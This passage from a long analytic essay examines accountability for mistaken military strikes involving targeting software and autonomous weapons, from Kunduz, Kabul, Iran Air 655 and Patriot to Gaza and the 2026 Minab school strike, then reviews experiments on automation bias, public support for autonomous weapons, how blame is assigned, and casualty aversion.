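The New Yorker's team left out drone strikes, which the military does not usually treat as crimes. Khan's reporting for The New York Times fills part of this gap. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page for the series reproduces her account of a July 2016 raid on Tokhar, a hamlet in Syria. US forces reported killing 85 fighters, but they had hit houses. Khan obtained more than 1,300 of the military's assessments of reported civilian deaths in the air war against Islamic State. None of the records she received contained a finding of wrongdoing or disciplinary action, and the military had made fewer than a dozen condolence payments.

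Those assessments suggest that *a* is close to zero for mistaken air strikes, at least in that campaign. Two better-known attacks had more thorough investigations.

On 3 October 2015, a US gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for about half an hour and killed 42 people. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières ran the hospital and had given its coordinates to the US military. The crew was looking for a government building that the Taliban had captured, about 400 metres away. They had taken off early without a proper briefing or the list of protected sites, and their data link had failed. After the aircraft moved to avoid a possible missile, its targeting system pointed them to an empty field, so they looked for the nearest building that matched the description. When they returned to their planned orbit, the system pointed to the correct building, but the crew trusted the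 description and attacked the hospital.

US military investigators found that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the laws of war. The army disciplined 16 people, including a general, with measures such as reprimands and removal from command, but no one stood trial. General Joseph Votel, who presented the findings, said the attack was not a war crime because it was unintentional. The United States paid about $6,000 for each person killed and $3,000 for each person injured, and set aside $5.7 million to rebuild the hospital. The charity asked for an independent international inquiry but never got one.

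The Kabul strike came during the evacuation of August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber had killed 13 US service members and many Afghans at the airport. Drone operators followed a white Toyota for about eight hours because they believed its driver was preparing another bomb. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group, and the containers he had been loading held water. The missile killed him and nine members of his family, including seven children. The Pentagon defended the strike until journalists refuted its account. The Air Force inspector general then found errors, confirmation bias and poor communication, but no violation of law. The defence secretary accepted a recommendation that nobody be punished. The Pentagon offered the relatives money and help moving to the United States.

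Investigators could say what had gone wrong in the attack that killed the Ahmadi family, but nobody was convicted or even reprimanded. If an autonomous weapon had killed them, a critic could have described the result in almost the same words. The Kunduz victims' families got more. They received small payments and a published, though heavily redacted, account, and some of the people involved were disciplined. Both attacks were unusually famous, while families in places like Tokhar had to wait years for a reporter to come.

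### When the software is part of the mistake

The *Vincennes* carried Aegis, then the US Navy's most advanced air-defence system, when it shot down Iran Air flight 655 in 1988. Navy investigators found that the system had recorded a climbing aircraft with a civilian transponder code, while crew members reported a descending fighter. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) slightly overstate this in *What is Human in Judgment?* when they write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this under extreme stress. Some later analysts also blame the displays. The system had changed the airliner's track number and given the old number to a different aircraft, which was descending.

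The captain later received a medal for his time in command. The United States' settlement with Iran came to more than $200,000 for each person who died, compared with $6,000 at Kunduz. Iran's lawsuit, not software, may explain the difference, since no government sued on behalf of the patients in Kunduz.

The Patriot deaths of 2003 are closer to what critics of automation fear. In March, near the Kuwaiti border, a Patriot battery classified a returning British Tornado as an anti-radar missile flying straight at it. The battery lacked some of its communications equipment, and a fault had probably stopped the Tornado's identification signal. With about a minute to decide, the Patriot crew accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen. Ten days later another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy fighter, killing the pilot, after the system had falsely reported an incoming missile.

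A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, later said that Patriot operated largely automatically and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. There is no public record of anyone being punished for either incident, or of a special payment to the families.

None of the errors in 1988, in 2003 or at Kunduz ended in a trial. In 1988 the crew overrode a system that was mostly right, while the crews in 2003 followed one that was wrong. At Kunduz the system was wrong at first and then right, and the crew relied on their own judgement. A rule to trust the software more would have helped in 1988 and at Kunduz, but it would have done nothing for the airmen in Iraq.

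### Gaza

Israel has confirmed that it uses software to help find targets in Gaza, but how much the software decides is disputed. In April 2024 the Israeli–Palestinian magazine +972 reported, based on interviews with six anonymous intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked some 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was male. The Israeli military replied that the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

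The public evidence on Israel's AI targeting is mostly testimony from officers whose names and records outsiders can't check, so Responsible Statecraft's *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?* goes too far in calling the Israeli case the "best forensically documented example" of AI targeting. Kahn and colleagues, relying on a Washington Post investigation, think early reports of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong. In their view, Lavender's output reflected how much confidence commanders required before a strike.

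If they are right, responsibility is easier to trace than it seemed from the first reports, because somebody chose the threshold. But that alone would not lead to punishment. The research group Action on Armed Violence found 52 incidents between October 2023 and June 2025 that Israel had said it was investigating or would investigate, and only one had ended in a prison sentence. The group relied on English-language news reports, so it may have missed some. Its figures don't separate strikes that used AI from strikes that didn't.

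Israel has sometimes acted quickly. In April 2024 its drones killed seven workers from the charity World Central Kitchen, most of them foreigners. Foreign governments demanded answers, and within days the army had dismissed two officers and reprimanded three commanders. That was more than it did in most of the cases with Palestinian victims.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US–Israeli war with Iran, a missile attack destroyed much of the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. Investigators for the UN Human Rights Council counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026). Iranian state media reported 168 dead.

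The attack was almost certainly American. Among other evidence, Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, said in May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with a US missile. The United States has still not formally accepted responsibility. In September the UN investigators said they had reasonable grounds to believe it had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. They concluded that the strike was aimed at the school itself, which would rule out a stray missile. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, according to *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, an Associated Press story in Gulf News.

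The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base. It had been inside the base until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016, according to satellite analysis by Amnesty International that Air Force Times cites. According to early reports of the Pentagon's inquiry, which Futurism relays from The New York Times, officers at Central Command had made the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. Two people confirmed to The Washington Post, in a story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that the initial inquiry pointed to a US strike and probably an intelligence error. The Los Angeles Times later reported, according to The Decoder, that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier and written a note, but the databases were not connected and the people choosing targets missed it.

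Accounts of AI's part in the attack are less consistent. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior US officials have said the Pentagon relied on the Maven targeting system to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. That does not establish that Maven picked the school. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blamed people working with old information. By October, Bloomberg was reporting that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Petraeus, a former general, was giving his opinion, but he is probably right that a person approved the strike.

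These accounts could all be true. If the school was still listed as part of the base, software could have ranked the entry highly and a person working from the same list could have approved it. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) names only AI in its headline, but reports that Bloomberg's sources described a mixture of old intelligence and imagery, staff cuts, and too much reliance on AI.

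An official explanation has been slow to come. On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target. Investigators began interviewing the service members involved that month, but the Pentagon delayed a related intelligence review, according to CNN reporting in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In July, lawmakers demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, advisers to the defence secretary told staff that the report would be withheld until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026).

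Central Command has meanwhile tightened its targeting procedures and now uses more AI to check intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. That may well be sensible, because software that compared old and new satellite images could have detected the wall.

| Case | What the software did | Who investigated | Who was punished | Who was paid |
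|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988: 290 killed | Recorded a climbing aircraft with a civilian code; crew reported a descending fighter | US Navy | Nobody, publicly | Families, $61.8 million after eight years |
| Patriot, 2003: 3 killed | Classified friendly aircraft as missiles or reported a false missile | US and British militaries | Nobody, publicly | No special payment on record |
| Kunduz, 2015: 42 killed | Pointed to a field, then to the right building | US military | 16 people, without trial | Families, about $6,000 per death |
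| Kabul, 2021: 10 killed | No known part in choosing the target | Air Force inspector general | Nobody | Money offered to relatives |
| Gaza, since 2023: no agreed count for AI-assisted strikes | Helped to find targets; extent disputed | Mostly the Israeli military | No known case over AI's role | No known scheme |
| Minab, 2026: at least 157 killed | Part of the targeting process; role unresolved | Pentagon and UN investigators | Nobody, publicly | No payment on record |

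Punishment was rare in these six cases, whether or not software was involved. This supports Heller's claim about honest mistakes and counts against premise 4 of the trade-off, that someone is usually held to account when soldiers kill wrongfully. Six cases are too few to give a reliable rate of punishment, and these were chosen because they are famous. But famous cases usually get more scrutiny, so people are probably held to account even less often for lesser-known mistakes.

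AI still gives investigators more to work out. After the Kabul strike, they could ask the people who misread the video what they had thought they saw. At Minab they also have to work out what Maven recommended and why, and whether the reviewers would have chosen the site without it. The software's records may show this, but they help the victims' families only if the army lets someone outside it see them. So far, the Pentagon's reluctance to publish seems a bigger obstacle at Minab than any missing evidence.

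### The nearest human

According to Futurism, officials told The New York Times that the bombing of the school was ultimately "human error", whatever the inquiry found about AI. Blaming human error can create what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", in which a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, protecting the reputation of the technology and its makers. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

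Elish developed the idea partly from the history of aviation. Bo quotes her finding that as automation took over more of the flying, responsibility stayed with the pilot. A more recent example is the self-driving Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 as she pushed her bicycle across a street in Arizona. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was in control. Prosecutors decided that the company was not criminally liable but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She had reportedly been streaming a television show and bore some of the blame, but people are bad at watching a machine that seldom needs them, which was her job.

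The crews in the *Vincennes* and Patriot cases would have made convenient scapegoats, but the military protected them. So far, soldiers seem more likely to escape blame than to take it unfairly. But the New Yorker's data suggest that when punishment comes, it falls on junior people, since commanders were almost never punished for their subordinates' crimes. This gives some support to Danaher's worry about scapegoats, though it doesn't prove it, because the subordinates may have deserved their punishment.

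"Human error" is true of Minab in the sense that people built the databases, cut the staff and set the pace of the bombing. But the phrase makes people think of the last person to approve the target. If that person was looking at an old file that showed a military compound, the mistake was probably one of Kwik's forced errors. Blaming the AI also draws attention away from whoever let the target list go out of date.

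### Can the person in charge catch the error?

It is fair to blame an officer for approving a bad recommendation only if she had a real chance to see that it was bad. Automation bias makes this less likely. It can lead people to follow wrong advice from a machine, as the Patriot crews did (an error of commission), or to fail to act because the machine gave no warning (an error of omission). In 2016 David Lyell and Enrico Coiera reviewed earlier experiments and found that people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

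Kahn and colleagues tested whether military training helps. In May 2025 they recruited 236 of the 529 cadets they had invited from West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022, all aged 25 or under and with some university education.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the taper of its wings, the shape of its wing tips, and its tail. They did five practice rounds and then ten real ones, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, after they answered, they received advice that supposedly came from either an AI or a human analyst. They could then keep their first answer or change it. The experimenters described the adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in training, and randomly varied whether the advice was right.

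To measure automation bias, the researchers looked at AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft for themselves.

| Result | Cadets | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not switch when the AI's advice was right | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong, after adjustment | 8.3% | 18.2% |

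The cadets were less than half as likely to follow the AI into an error. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser was supposedly well tested and in 4.6 percent when it wasn't. Whether the adviser was a person or an AI mattered much less to them.

The researchers take the 44.4 percent as a sign of algorithm aversion, meaning too little trust in good advice, which is how they read the *Vincennes* case. This figure is probably misleading. They describe the analysis as covering rounds where the AI disagreed with the participant. But 236 cadets in five easy rounds, with AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, would give

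236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524 rounds

in total, which is very close to the 516 they analysed. It looks as if they included rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, many of these supposed rejections came from cadets who were right the first time and had no reason to switch. The results for wrong advice are less exposed to this problem, since they count people who actually changed their answers.

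The researchers acknowledge limits to the main result. The cadets were future officers taking a survey for a little course credit, with nobody's life at stake. They also differed from the comparison group in more than training. In the practice rounds they identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly, against 52 percent for the others, though the difference in automation bias remained after the researchers controlled for this. The test could not measure errors of omission. Many young people also started using AI every day during the three years between the two surveys.

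Even a low rate of automation bias can add up when a system suggests many targets. On the first day of the Iran war, Maven with Claude reportedly suggested about 1,000. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of them were wrong. Reviewers who resisted bad advice as well as the cadets did would approve 8.3% of those 20, or between one and two. Reviewers like the comparison group would approve between three and four.

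Real reviewers may well do worse. The cadets had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's, which probably made them more independent. Someone approving a list of proposed targets sees the machine's answer first. In the easier rounds, the cadets could also check the advice against the aircraft in front of them. The researchers left the harder rounds out of this analysis because one feature was hidden, so participants couldn't check the advice. Those rounds are closer to the position of a reviewer at Minab whose file still showed the school inside the base.

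## How do people judge deaths caused by machines?

Most people who hear about an attack like the one at Minab will form opinions about it without ever reading an investigator's report. They may have views on whether an army should use such weapons or software at all, and on who is to blame for the deaths. Someone may favour a weapon because it hits fewer civilians than human soldiers do, and still want somebody punished when it hits a family. Researchers have studied both approval and blame, mostly with polls and with experiments in which people read about an imaginary attack.

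### What the polls ask

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons care about opinion polls for legal as well as political reasons. The Martens Clause, a passage in the laws of war, refers to the "dictates of public conscience", and campaigners argue that autonomous weapons violate those dictates because most people oppose such weapons.

In December 2020, Ipsos polled people in 28 countries about autonomous weapons. Sixty-two percent opposed using them, 21 percent were in favour and 17 percent were unsure, according to Human Rights Watch's *killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021). The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which Human Rights Watch co-founded, commissioned the poll. An earlier Ipsos poll, *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, produced almost the same result. The earlier poll described weapons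 capable of "independently selecting targets and attacking those targets without human intervention". That is a fair description, but people had nothing to compare the weapons with, and some of those who objected may simply dislike weapons or war.

People are more likely to support autonomous weapons when they are given a reason to. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of attitude research, summarises a 2015 experiment in the United States by the political scientist Michael Horowitz. In it, 41 percent of participants supported autonomous weapons described as offensive and no more effective than the alternatives, while 61 percent supported those described as more effective and as protecting American soldiers.

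Remote-controlled weapons would protect those soldiers too, so it is more useful to ask people to choose between remote-controlled and autonomous weapons. In another 2015 survey in the same review, by the Open Roboethics Institute, 71 percent said they would rather their country fought with the remote-controlled ones.

### A lower error rate changes many minds

In June 2022, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023, *Algorithmic Aversion?*) asked 999 Americans to choose between a remote-controlled drone and an autonomous one. In their scenario, a UN-mandated force fighting Boko Haram, an insurgent group in Nigeria, learns of a suspected training camp in a village, and its commander can send either drone. A human pilot decides what the remote-controlled drone hits, while a computer program decides for the autonomous one. Either drone would keep the UN troops out of danger but might hit civilians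 by mistake. Because the troops are equally safe with both drones, the answers show what people think of autonomy itself.

Only 7 percent of the group that read nothing more chose the autonomous drone. The other groups also read how often each drone had mistaken civilians for insurgents in earlier operations. The researchers compared the groups using odds, the number of people who chose the autonomous drone divided by the number who didn't. The last column of the table converts their odds ratios into approximate percentages.

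| What participants read about errors | Odds ratio against the row above | Approximate share choosing the autonomous drone |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 7% |
| Both drones are equally likely to hit civilians by mistake | 2.0 | 13% |
| The remote-controlled drone is modestly more likely to | 10.2 | 61% |
| The remote-controlled drone is much more likely to | 1.2 (not significant) | 66% |

For example, 7 percent corresponds to odds of 0.07/0.93, or about 0.075. Doubling that gives about 0.15, and 0.15/1.15 is about 13 percent.

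A modest advantage in accuracy therefore persuaded nearly half the participants, and a larger one persuaded few more. About a third still chose the human pilot after reading that he was much more likely to kill civilians by mistake. In *Too brutal for war*, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) found a similar pattern when they asked 1,046 Americans to compare strikes with weapons ranging from cyber attacks to nuclear bombs. Expected civilian casualties mattered most, but people still preferred some kinds of weapon to others when casualties and effectiveness were the same. Their experiment didn't include autonomous weapons, but the third who kept the pilot may similarly have been reacting to the kind of weapon.

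The 7 percent figure probably makes opposition look stronger than it is, because participants had to pick one drone. Someone who would accept either but slightly prefers a pilot counts the same as someone who would ban autonomous weapons. Many people also assume that the machine will make more mistakes. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka asked another 300 Americans to guess how likely each drone was to hit the wrong target. The average guess was about 55 percent for the autonomous drone and 37 percent for the remote-controlled one.

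About 87 percent still wanted the pilot when the risks were equal, so beliefs about errors can't be the whole explanation. Some participants wrote that computers have no compassion, or that killing "needs to be done by human hands". In a follow-up survey, those who worried more about human dignity were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone.

### Does the public care who answers?

Accountability made much less difference. Another group read that the two drones were equally risky and that officers in the chain of command would be held accountable if the strike unlawfully killed civilians. They were no more likely to choose the autonomous drone than people who read only about equal risk. Participants seldom mentioned responsibility when they explained their choices in their own words.

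In a separate survey that asked 1,037 Americans about accountability directly, 57 percent thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for civilian deaths if the drone was autonomous, and 55 percent thought it would be harder to assign moral responsibility. But people who thought so were no less likely to choose the autonomous drone.

These results seem to conflict with the 2020 Ipsos poll, in which 53 percent of those who opposed autonomous weapons agreed that such weapons would be unaccountable. The difference is probably due to how the researchers asked. People easily agree with a reason that a pollster offers, even if it had little to do with how they formed their opinion.

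The experiment could also easily have missed a real difference of five percentage points, because each of the two groups had about 195 people and about 13 percent of them chose the autonomous drone. It would have detected a difference close to the 48 points that better accuracy produced.

A more serious limit is that the researchers tested the effect of promising accountability, but not of warning that there would be none. Many participants may have assumed that somebody would answer for the deaths whichever drone the commander sent. Others may have doubted the promise, with good reason, since the US military has rarely punished anyone for mistaken air strikes. The experiment shows that promising to hold officers accountable raises support for the weapon only a little, while evidence that it makes fewer errors raises support a lot. It doesn't show that Americans would accept an accurate weapon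 if they knew that nobody would answer for its mistakes.

### Outside the United States

Most such experiments have used American participants and terrorist targets, whom people may be more willing to see killed. For *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, and varied whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to Peace Research Center Prague's summary, *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about the risk of hitting the wrong target had similar effects in all four countries, and the type of enemy had no significant effect. Support for autonomous weapons was higher in China than in the other three countries.

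The Chinese result seems inconsistent with the earlier Ipsos poll, in which 60 percent of Chinese respondents opposed autonomous weapons, compared with 52 percent of Americans and 46 percent of Brazilians. Much of the gap between China and the United States arises because only 8 percent of Chinese respondents took neither side, compared with 24 percent of Americans. Among those who took a side, support was 35 percent in China, 32 percent in the United States and 44 percent in Brazil. The results of the poll and the experiment therefore still differ on whether Brazilians or Chinese are more favorable to these weapons.

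Like the experiment, a larger survey found Chinese opinion comparatively favourable. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in January 2026, 1,000 each in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Taiwan, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland. Participants rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI on a scale from 1 to 7. These included studying satellite images for supply routes, identifying targets for air strikes, and operating a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

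The system that kills without human intervention got the lowest rating in every country, but its average fell below the scale's midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom (3.89). The Ipsos polls, by contrast, found a clear majority against autonomous weapons. The questions differ too much to tell whether opinion has softened during the war in Ukraine. Ipsos asked about using the weapons in war, while Jungherr and colleagues described a defensive system firing at enemy units, without mentioning civilians.

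They also asked whether people rejected lethal autonomy on principle, for example because machines should never make decisions about life and death without human control. Those who did gave the autonomous system lower ratings, but their ratings across all six uses were hardly different from anyone else's. A belief that AI is good for society predicted support for military AI far better. Principled objections seem to apply mainly to the machine that fires by itself, and much less to software that recommends targets for a person to approve. That is a fairly narrow objection, since a wrong recommendation can kill just as many people. (The survey took place before the war with Iran began, so it can't show whether the school at Minab changed anyone's mind.)

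*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* reports that Japanese participants in a 2024 survey by Arai and Matsumoto showed no significant preference for remote-controlled weapons over autonomous ones. This seems to contradict the American results, but the Japanese participants faced a different choice. They decided whether to send soldiers or autonomous weapons into a city, and then, separately, whether to send soldiers or remote-controlled weapons. Sending soldiers would cause 210 casualties, including 100 civilians, while sending autonomous weapons would cause only 100 in total. People may not notice that they prefer a human pilot to a program if they never have to choose between the two, especially when either would more than halve the casualties.

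### From the operator to the commander

People who approve of a weapon may still blame someone for what it does. In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) ran three experiments on a representative sample of the US public, varying how much a drone system did by itself. When a mistake killed civilians, people blamed the drone's operator less if the drone had more autonomy.

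This seems reasonable, because an operator who didn't choose the target has done less to cause the death. It is also mildly reassuring about Elish's moral crumple zone, because people, at least in these experiments, blame an operator less when he had less control.

Zwald and colleagues also found that autonomy had little effect on how reliable people thought the system was. The Americans who guessed error rates of 55 and 37 percent saw a large difference, but they were comparing two drones side by side, which encourages people to look for differences. If each of Zwald's participants saw only one level of autonomy, as is usual in such experiments, they had nothing to compare it with.

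If people blame the operator less, they may be blaming someone else instead or assigning less blame overall. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, tested this with a version of Sparrow's example of the bombed soldiers. In their story, General Smith sends an aircraft to attack an enemy metal factory, but the pilot instead bombs a column of surrendering soldiers and kills them all. Some participants read that the pilot was Woods, an experienced human, and others that it was EMEX2, an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions". They rated how morally responsible the pilot and the general were, from 1 to 7.

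The 307 participants thought the bombing equally wrong in both versions, but they divided the responsibility differently. The table gives the differences as Cohen's *d*, which divides the gap between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Country | Participants | How much less responsible the robot was than the human pilot | How much more responsible the general was for sending the robot |
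|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 103 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Japan | 87 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Germany | 117 | 1.22 | 0.73 |

When Kneer and Christen averaged the ratings of pilot and general, they found no significant difference between the two versions. This fits Danaher's prediction that people will keep looking for someone to hold responsible even when a machine has done the killing. Kneer and Christen write at one point that people partly excuse humans higher up the chain of command who work with an autonomous system, but their ratings show the opposite.

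The average obscures a difference in accountability, though, because half of it is the robot's rating. In the human version, participants held two people responsible, both of whom could explain themselves and stand trial. In the robot version, only the general could do so, and whatever responsibility participants assigned to EMEX2 does nothing for the victims' families. The general's higher rating makes up for only some of this.

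In the United States and Germany, people clearly held the general responsible when he sent a robot, but not when he sent a human pilot. Yet under the rules on command responsibility, he would be easier to convict if the pilot was human, because a robot can't commit a crime. People may therefore expect a commander to answer for an autonomous weapon in the cases where a court would have the most trouble convicting him.

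Himmelreich would agree with the public, since he thinks a commander is responsible for the risk she takes when she sends such a weapon. Sparrow would see the public's view as a warning that officers will take the blame for decisions they didn't make.

### Blaming the machine

Kneer and Christen's participants in the United States and Germany rated the robot's moral responsibility above the middle of the scale, and those in Japan rated it close to the middle. These results mostly contradict Sparrow's expectation that people would be reluctant to hold a machine morally responsible.

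The story encourages this answer because it describes a machine that makes its own decisions and deviates from its mission by bombing people who are surrendering. Participants are then asked how responsible the machine is. People blame a machine less when it is less clear what it did. In *Hazardous machinery*, Dawtry and Callan (2023) had 282 people read about a military raid to capture or kill a terrorist. An officer orders a technical operator to send in a robot shaped like a human. In circumstances that are "not fully clear", the robot fires its machine gun, and the team later finds two dead men and a wounded girl, who also dies.

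Half the participants had read that the robot had advanced sensors, could recognise people and objects well, and needed little human oversight. The others had read about a simpler model. The average blame for the girl's death, on a scale from 1 to 7, was:

| Who was blamed | Simpler robot | More sophisticated robot |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | 2.95 | 3.53 |
| Officer | 5.03 | 5.02 |
| Operator | 4.90 | 4.73 |

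People blamed the more sophisticated robot more than the simpler one (*d* = 0.33), but they blamed both humans much more than either robot. In two other experiments, with 145 and 143 people, Dawtry and Callan found that calling a machine an "autonomous robot" increased the blame it received for an otherwise identical accident by about a third of a point. The accidents took place in settings ranging from factories to hospitals. The label made people think the machine was better able to plan and control itself, which seems to explain the extra blame.

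Many people still don't accept that a machine can be to blame. Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, in *AI in the Sky*, asked 720 people about a dilemma from the film *Eye in the Sky*. Terrorists are preparing a suicide bombing, and commanders have approved a missile strike to stop them, but a child is in the blast zone. A human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI then either launches the missile or cancels the strike. When participants explained their judgements in writing, 51 percent of those who read about the drone and 29 percent of those who read about the AI wrote something like "it's a machine".

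Malle and colleagues analysed only the responses of people who accept that a machine can make moral decisions. Among them, 26 percent thought the human pilot was wrong to cancel the strike and 15 percent thought he was wrong to launch it. The pattern was reversed for the two machines, with 20 percent objecting to cancelling and 28 percent to launching. Blame followed the same pattern (*d* = 0.22), and a second experiment with 549 people confirmed it (*d* = 0.26).

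Participants thought the human, the drone and the AI were about equally obliged to launch, so at least in this story, they didn't hold machines to a stricter rule against killing a child. Malle and colleagues think the difference in blame comes from excuses. A pilot who launches is carrying out a strike that his commanders approved, so people blame him less if the child dies, and they blame him more if he cancels against the commanders' wishes. People don't extend the same excuse to a machine, perhaps because they don't imagine it as part of a chain of command.

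The third experiment, with 556 people, gives this explanation some support. When the commanders gave the pilot full authority to decide, the extra blame he got for cancelling fell from more than 20 points out of 100 to 8.5. That change just missed statistical significance, so the explanation remains unproven. If it is right, people may judge a soldier who kills a civilian under orders less harshly than a machine that does the same.

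### Why the results on blame differ

Experiments on how people judge the humans in charge appear to have produced three different results. Zwald and colleagues found that people blame the operator less as machines become more autonomous, Kneer and Christen found that people hold the commander more responsible, and Dawtry and Callan found no change for either.

The studies asked about people with different jobs. Zwald's operator has less control when the machine has more. Kneer and Christen's general makes an extra choice when he entrusts the mission to a robot instead of a pilot. In Dawtry and Callan's story, the officer and the operator send out an armed robot in both versions, so their decisions hardly differ. That experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.33 or larger. Blame for the operator did fall slightly, so the experiment may have missed a modest shift like the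 one Zwald found.

On this reading, people blame whoever made the decision that led to the death. They would then blame the officer who launched the loitering munition at the ammunition truck more than her title suggests. Even if she thinks of herself as an operator, she is more like General Smith because she chose to send a machine that would pick its own target.

Findings also differ somewhat on whether people judge machines as they judge humans. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) ran three experiments with 628 people, using stories about driving, medicine and the military in which a human and a machine each act independently. Participants blamed whichever one broke a rule, regardless of whether it was the human or the machine. Kneer and Christen's participants, by contrast, held the robot less responsible than a human who did the same thing.

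In Meier's stories, participants can compare the human and the machine directly, and one may have behaved properly while the other didn't, which probably draws attention to how each behaved. Kneer and Christen's participants read about only one pilot, so they had to decide how much responsibility, if any, a machine can bear.

Meier and colleagues also found that the more people blamed one party, the less they blamed the other. An army or manufacturer could therefore try to avoid blame by describing its weapon as highly intelligent, so that the public blames the weapon instead. Kneer and Christen warn of such manipulation, but Dawtry and Callan's results suggest it may not work very well. Their more sophisticated robot attracted more blame, but the officer who sent it got no less. People who blamed the robot more did tend to blame the officer less, but the correlation was weak (−0.16).

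### From a questionnaire to a real death

Malle and colleagues paid participants 35 cents for a task that took about three and a half minutes. Such experiments are good for measuring how one change to a story affects people's answers, but they are much less informative about how a country would react to photographs of dead children, weeks of news coverage and a government that denies responsibility.

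Researchers can state in an experiment that one drone makes fewer mistakes, but in a real war the public would have to trust the government's claim that it does. People who remember that the Pentagon at first defended the Kabul strike may be reluctant to do so.

Earlier psychological research cited by Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka found that people forgive human errors more readily than machine errors, and that seeing an algorithm make a mistake can put them off using it. Participants in their own study chose a drone before anything had gone wrong. A government could therefore win support for an autonomous weapon by pointing to its low error rate, then lose that support after one widely filmed mistake, even if the error rate was as promised.

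Rating someone as responsible is also different from wanting them punished. General Smith's higher score might mean that people want him in prison, or equally that they want an explanation or an apology, but Kneer and Christen didn't ask which. Their results therefore support Danaher's claim that people look for someone to blame better than they support his claim that people want that person punished, which is central to his retribution gap.

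These studies also provide little evidence about the views of the people who would be most affected. The Americans who chose a drone for a Nigerian village were not in danger from it, and no villagers took part. Jungherr and colleagues note that none of their nine countries is an active war zone and that they left out Ukraine, Russia and Israel. The Open Roboethics Institute did ask people to imagine being the target in its 2015 survey. Sixty percent said they would rather be attacked by a remote-controlled weapon than an autonomous one, though few of them probably expected to face either.

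## Do societies accept war more easily when machines are lost instead of soldiers?

Public support for a military operation tends to fall as more of the country's own soldiers die or are expected to die. Political scientists call this casualty aversion. Critics of military robots worry that leaders may find it easier to start wars if none of their own soldiers die, and that the extra wars could kill more people than the robots save.

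### Deaths or defeats

In the early 1970s the political scientist John Mueller compared polls from the Korean and Vietnam wars. In both, public support started high and fell by about 15 percentage points each time American casualties grew tenfold, so it fell as much between 100 and 1,000 casualties as between 10,000 and 100,000. If the casualties themselves caused this decline, an army that used machines to avoid nine in ten of its casualties would have about 15 points more support at any stage of a war.

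However, cumulative casualties can only rise, so they will also correlate with anything else that wears down support over time. *Success Matters* (Feaver, Gelpi and Reifler, 2005) used polls about Iraq to argue that Americans will tolerate many deaths if they think a war is right and, above all, likely to succeed. Korea fits this argument. According to History News Network, 66 percent supported the war in an August 1950 poll, but only 39 percent did by December, after Chinese forces had intervened and inflicted a series of defeats. It also reports that support rose again once US troops had halted the Chinese offensive, even as American deaths passed 20,000, whereas Mueller's curve can only fall as deaths accumulate.

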